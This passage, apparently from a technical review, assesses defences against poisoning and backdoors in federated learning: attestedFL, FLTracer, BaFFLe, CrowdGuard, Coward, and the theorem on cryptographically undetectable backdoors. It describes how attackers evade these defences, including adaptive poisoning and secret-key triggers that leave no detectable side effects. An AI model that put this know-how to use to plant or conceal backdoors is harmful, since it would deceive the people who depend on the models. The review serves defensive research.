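The third test checks whether a client's uploads are becoming less accurate over time, rather than whether they are as accurate as other clients' uploads. This helps honest clients with unusual data, such as the specialist in the FedVal example, whose upload may score 22% every round and still pass. The validation examples need only be similar to the clients' data.

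Al Mallah and colleagues tested the system on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and smartphone trip data from Montréal, which the model used to infer how each person was travelling. On the trip data, the distance, direction and error tests separately raised accuracy under attack by 41%, 45% and 43% on average, and all three together raised it by 50%. On MNIST, the separate gains were 98.5%, 75.7% and 97.1%. On CIFAR-10, the full system raised accuracy by 53.4%. These are probably relative increases, since a gain of 98.5 percentage points would mean the undefended model was right at most 1.5% of the time.

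They also tried the error test on its own against attackers who behaved honestly in some rounds. Accuracy rose by 7% to 67%, depending on the dataset and attack pattern.

The results are encouraging, but Al Mallah and colleagues report no false positive rates. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments also did not test the system's main advantage, its tolerance of unusual clients, because all clients drew from copies of the same training set.

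The distance test cannot have worked as described, either. In the text, the server rejects clients whose rate is more than four standard deviations below the average, but the formula accepts only those clients. With ten clients, as in the Montréal experiment, no value can be more than three standard deviations from the average, so the rule in the text would reject no clients and the formula would reject all of them.

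The attackers in these experiments made up their updates without training, which produces erratic behaviour. A client that trains normally and adds the same small error each round would be harder to find. It starts every round from the global model, so its error on the validation set will fall as long as the other clients are improving that model. If an attack makes the global model worse, honest clients also start from the damaged model, and their errors may rise through no fault of their own.

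### What tracking requires of the server

To track clients over time, the server needs to see each client's model separately and know who sent it, which rules out secure aggregation. It also needs the same clients to take part repeatedly. The server can soon build a useful record for a hospital that takes part in every round, but not for a phone it picks once in a thousand rounds.

For attestedFL, the server stores each client's previous model and a short series of past measurements. For the CIFAR-10 network, with 11 million parameters, the models of 50 clients would take up about 2.2 GB. The server also needs a warm-up period, ten rounds in the MNIST experiment, before it has anything to compare. The defence made a round with 50 clients on MNIST take about 2.8 times as long, although Al Mallah and colleagues had not optimised their code.

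Later work has tried to separate an attack from an ordinary change in a client's data. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) predicts each client's next state from its earlier ones with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, and treats an abrupt departure from the prediction as a sign of an attack. It combines this with comparisons between clients. The paper reports that the whole system detected over 96.88% of attacks on average on non-IID data, with fewer than 2.67% false positives. The tracking mainly targets backdoors.

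FLTracer assumes that an honest client's data change slowly if at all. Zhang and colleagues accept that the server will exclude some honest clients whose data change suddenly, such as a hospital with a new scanner. The tracking also depends on a client behaving differently once its attack begins. A client that is malicious from its first round shows no such change, and one that becomes harmful very gradually may look like an honest client whose data are drifting.

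## BaFFLe and the limits of overall accuracy against targeted poisoning

A backdoor may never measurably reduce accuracy, unlike untargeted poisoning, whose small errors add up over the rounds. A server that tests accuracy can therefore accept every upload while the backdoor stays in place.

### Why a validation set misses a backdoor

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs. The probability that a random validation set of 10,000 examples contains no such input is

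(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If the set contains one and the model gets it wrong, measured accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy also gets about 1,000 other examples wrong, and the server has no reason to pick out that one.

Adding labelled examples helps very slowly. The server needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger input. It needs far more to notice the effect on accuracy, because the backdoor lowers true accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. Suppose that two successive global models differ on 1% of inputs for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, with one right and the other wrong. The server would then need about 400 million examples for the backdoor's effect to reach two standard errors.

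Measuring loss instead of accuracy makes little difference here. If the backdoor raises the loss on a trigger input from 0.1 to 10, the average loss over all inputs rises by about 0.0001.

Some triggers never occur naturally, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to a picture. A validation set of ordinary pictures contains none of these, however large it is.

Bhagoji and colleagues found that a targeted attack could pass the server's accuracy check in almost every round while the global model still trained well. Testing by clients does not solve the problem either. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) tested Zhao and colleagues' system, in which clients vote on averaged sub-models, with nine malicious clients out of 20. The resulting global model classified every trigger input as the attackers wanted, and its accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 62.0% without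 an attack.

### How BaFFLe works

In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) proposed a check that needs no trigger inputs. They expected that inserting a backdoor would change the model's errors on ordinary inputs from one or two classes, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 validation images, 100 from each of ten classes. The attacker wants certain cars classified as birds.

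| Images classified wrongly | Previous model | New model, no attack | New model, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Birds | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Other eight classes | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Total | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Other images mistaken for birds | 13 | 13 | 19 |

The backdoored model has the same overall accuracy as the previous one, but it makes twice as many errors on cars and mistakes more images for birds.

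FedVal also scores classes separately, to protect honest clients with unusual data. BaFFLe does so to find sudden changes in the global model:

1. The server merges the updates into a new global model. It sends this model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the most recent models that it accepted.
2. Each of these validators runs all the models on its own labelled data. For every class, it measures how many examples of that class a model gets wrong, and how many other examples the model wrongly assigns to that class.
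3. The validator calculates how much these error rates changed from each model to the next.
4. If the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones, the validator votes to reject the new model.
5. If at least q validators vote to reject it, the server discards the round and goes back to the previous model.

With ten classes, each change between two models consists of 20 numbers, which the validator treats as a point in 20-dimensional space. To test whether the point is an outlier, the validator calculates its local outlier factor by comparing the point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 indicates that the point is normal.

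As a one-dimensional example, suppose the error rate on cars changed by −0.2, 0, +0.1 and +0.3 percentage points in recent rounds, and then by +6. The first four changes are within half a point of one another, but the last is about six points away from them, so its local outlier factor is far above 1.

In the main tests, the validator looked back over 20 accepted models and compared each change with its ten nearest neighbours. It objected if the latest factor was higher than the average of the last five accepted rounds. This threshold is strict because an honest round can easily be slightly more unusual than the recent average. When the server ran the test alone on CIFAR-10 with these settings, it rejected between 11% and 19% of honest rounds.

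Voting removes most of the false alarms that individual validators raise. If each of ten validators raised a false alarm in 15% of honest rounds, independently of the others, five or more would object in only about 1% of those rounds.

Andreina and colleagues used q = 5 in most tests. A lower q catches more attacks but rejects more honest rounds. The value of q must also be higher than the number of malicious validators, or they could reject any model they chose.

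The validators test only the merged model, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation. SLVR also keeps individual updates hidden, but it tests each client's upload separately. BaFFLe's extra communication is modest, at about 200 MB per selected client for the 20 earlier models, or about 20 MB with compression. To save time, the clients selected for the next round can validate the current model before training.

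### The reported results

Andreina and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST with 3,550. The clients' data were mildly uneven (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9), and ten clients trained in each round. One malicious client inserted the backdoor in a single round. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor was meant to make the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and no validator had such images. On FEMNIST, it was meant to make the model classify one entire class of characters as another.

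Each run started from a model that had trained for 10,000 rounds without an attack and was more than 90% accurate. After another 20 clean rounds to build a history, the attacker poisoned three of the next 30 rounds. The researchers repeated this five times for each setting.

These are the results when only clients voted, with q = 5. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

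| Earlier models in the comparison | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | CIFAR-10: honest rounds rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed | FEMNIST: honest rounds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 0.7–2.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% |

When the server also voted, BaFFLe again caught every attack using 20 earlier models, and it rejected at most 4.3% of honest rounds. The paper's main reported result, 100% detection with a false-positive rate below 5%, is based on these figures.

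### What these figures depend on

How well BaFFLe detects attacks depends heavily on how many earlier models are in its history. With ten, it missed every attack on FEMNIST, and with 30 it missed up to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 because it did best in these same tests. An operator with a different dataset would not know the right number without running trial attacks.

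Each setting also had only 15 attacks, so even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence, if the attacks were independent).

The FEMNIST attack made the model misclassify an entire class, so any client with enough examples of that class would easily detect it. The CIFAR-10 attack is a better test of whether a rare trigger has detectable side effects.

BaFFLe also needs a fairly stable model. Early in training, error rates change sharply from round to round even without an attack, so validators mistakenly reject honest models. Andreina and colleagues therefore tried starting the defence at round 530 of a new run, after two attacks that nobody could have detected. On CIFAR-10, these early backdoors faded within about a round because the model was still changing quickly. Across both datasets, BaFFLe missed only one of the later attacks.

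**An attacker who knows the defence.** In another CIFAR-10 test, the attacker designed each poisoned model to pass the outlier test on the attacker's own data. Clients and server together still caught all of these attacks. Clients alone missed 11% in one of the three data splits, and the server alone missed 33% in two of them. (These are multiples of one ninth, so each rate probably comes from only nine attacks.)

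Andreina and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot control the model's errors on the validators' data because it cannot see those data. This argument is sensible when clients' data differ but weaker when they are similar, because the attacker can then infer much about the validators' data from its own.

Andreina and colleagues calculate that BaFFLe can tolerate three malicious validators out of ten if 40% to 50% of the honest ones fail to notice an attack. They based this estimate on the votes in their tests and did not simulate validators who lie.

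Even under BaFFLe's assumptions, the rejection threshold leaves little room for error. Suppose three of ten validators are malicious and approve a poisoned model, and 40% of the seven honest ones miss the attack. About four validators then object, so the usual threshold of five would let the attack through. With a threshold of four, three malicious validators and one honest false alarm could reject a clean model. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a random group of ten validators includes at least four malicious ones in about 11% of rounds.

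When BaFFLe rejects a model, the server loses the whole round, including the honest updates. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and attack whenever they are picked, and the server picks 10 clients at random each round. At least one attacker will be present in about 67% of rounds, so perfect detection would discard about two thirds of the rounds. Under secure aggregation, the server also can't tell which clients to exclude next time. An attacker can therefore still disrupt training by triggering rejections, even if BaFFLe stops the backdoor.

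### Later evaluations

Rieger and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who trained the poisoned model to stay close to normal behaviour. They started from round 100 and allowed 30 clean rounds before the attack. The final model classified 80% of trigger inputs as the attacker wanted.

The CrowdGuard paper attributes BaFFLe's failure to its using only the model's final answers, which an attacker will always try to keep normal. In CrowdGuard, clients also compare the activity in the model's inner layers. This system stopped the attack completely in the same test.

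*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared BaFFLe with several other defences on three image and two text datasets. When four of ten clients were malicious and attacked in successive rounds, BaFFLe lowered the attack's success rate by about 25 percentage points on average, but the rate stayed above 45%. The paper's own method, which compares how the uploaded models respond to pairs of test examples, kept it below 5%.

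BaFFLe detected attacks better on text than on images. According to Zhang and colleagues, the text attack visibly raised the error on validation data, while the image attack did not. Nobody could tell from overall accuracy which image models had the backdoor. The undefended models had average accuracies of 97.4% on MNIST, 67.2% on CIFAR-10 and 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST. With the researchers' own defence, which removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, the accuracies were 97.8%, 65.7% and 86.4%.

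Both teams were promoting rival methods, and neither tested BaFFLe under the original conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran only 20 training rounds on the image datasets and used a history of ten models, the length that had failed on FEMNIST. These results therefore do not refute the original figures. But an operator may not have a mature model and a long attack-free history either, in which case the later results probably indicate BaFFLe's performance better.

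### Backdoors that no amount of testing can find

BaFFLe relies on the backdoor having side effects on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a backdoor can exist without side effects that a tester could find.

They give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. However, the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

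The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to a model trained by any method so that no efficient algorithm can detect it by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

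The two models would therefore make the same errors in every class on any validation set the server could realistically collect, so a larger set or a better outlier test would not help.

The theorem does not cover a server that also sees the model's parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide this backdoor from someone who inspects the parameters. In ordinary federated learning the server has every client's parameters, and even under secure aggregation it has the global model's.

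They do prove a separate result for testers who see everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies only to particular simple models built on random features and relies on different cryptographic assumptions. It is an open question whether the same is possible for the deep networks people usually train.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains and delivers the whole model, whereas a malicious client controls only one upload among several. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would survive averaging with other clients' parameters. The attacker in the theorem can also change the structure of the network, which the server normally fixes in federated learning. A contest like Teutonic, where one participant's model replaces the global model outright, is closer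 to the bank's situation.

A user can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. Under certain conditions, this prevents very small changes to an input from changing the result. It fails if the trigger changes the input by more than the method was designed to handle, and too much noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

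### Coward: checking whether a watermark survives

In *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the server adds its own harmless backdoor, a watermark, to the global model before each round. It then checks whether the uploaded models still contain the watermark, rather than testing their accuracy on the real task.

For a model that classifies photographs, the server can create a watermark using pictures of handwritten characters. It adds a pattern to some of them and briefly trains the model to assign all pictures with that pattern to one chosen class. The clients then train the model as usual. Honest training weakens the watermark only slightly, but adding a second backdoor with a different target class tends to erase it. The server rejects any upload that assigns fewer than 5% of the watermarked pictures to the chosen class.

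The server therefore does not need data that resemble the clients' data, which removes one of the main difficulties of performance checks. However, it must see each upload separately, so Coward does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and one attacker active for the last 200 of 1,200 rounds. In BackdoorIndicator, an earlier method, the server also plants a pattern but treats the pattern's survival as a sign of an attack.

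| Dirichlet parameter | Caught: Coward | Caught: BackdoorIndicator | Caught: MultiKrum | Honest rejected: Coward | Honest rejected: BackdoorIndicator | Honest rejected: MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 3.9% | 23.0% | 34.1% |
| 0.6 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 62.0% | 9.2% | 26.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 93.0% | 57.5% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 38.1% |

These results are strong, but the false positives are not negligible. With nine honest clients and one attacker per round, a rate of 9.6% means the server rejects almost as many honest uploads as malicious ones. Li and colleagues found that models from honest clients with very uneven data are more likely to lose the watermark, so some of the false positives still fall on clients with unusual data. A higher threshold produces more false positives. In one test, raising it from 5% to 20% increased the false-positive rate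 from 2.6% to 13.9% without catching any more attackers.

The CIFAR-10 models also show how misleading accuracy can be. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, the global model under MultiKrum was 91.7% accurate, and the attack succeeded on 90.2% of inputs with the trigger. Under Coward, accuracy was slightly lower, at 90.4%, but the attack's success rate was only 10.0%. A model without a backdoor would have about the same rate if a tenth of the test pictures belonged to the target class.

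Coward compares each upload with the watermark instead of with other uploads, so it can work even when most clients are malicious. With seven attackers among the ten clients in a round, it detected all of them when they shared a target class and 86.2% when they worked independently towards different targets. Li and colleagues write that detection stayed above 99% in all of these tests, but their table contradicts this.

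They also tested an attacker who knew about the watermark but had to guess its class, making a new guess every round. The attacker tried to preserve the watermark while inserting a backdoor. Coward's detection rate fell from 100% to 62.5%, but preserving the watermark weakened the backdoor, which worked on only 22.9% of trigger inputs in the global model, compared with 91.2% without a defence.

This conflict may disappear if the attacker's backdoor and the watermark have the same target class. Li and colleagues explain that two backdoors with the same target tend to coexist, and in their standard tests they gave the attacker and the watermark different targets. With ten classes, an attacker who picks a target at random will pick the watermark's class one time in ten, and may then leave enough of the watermark intact to pass.
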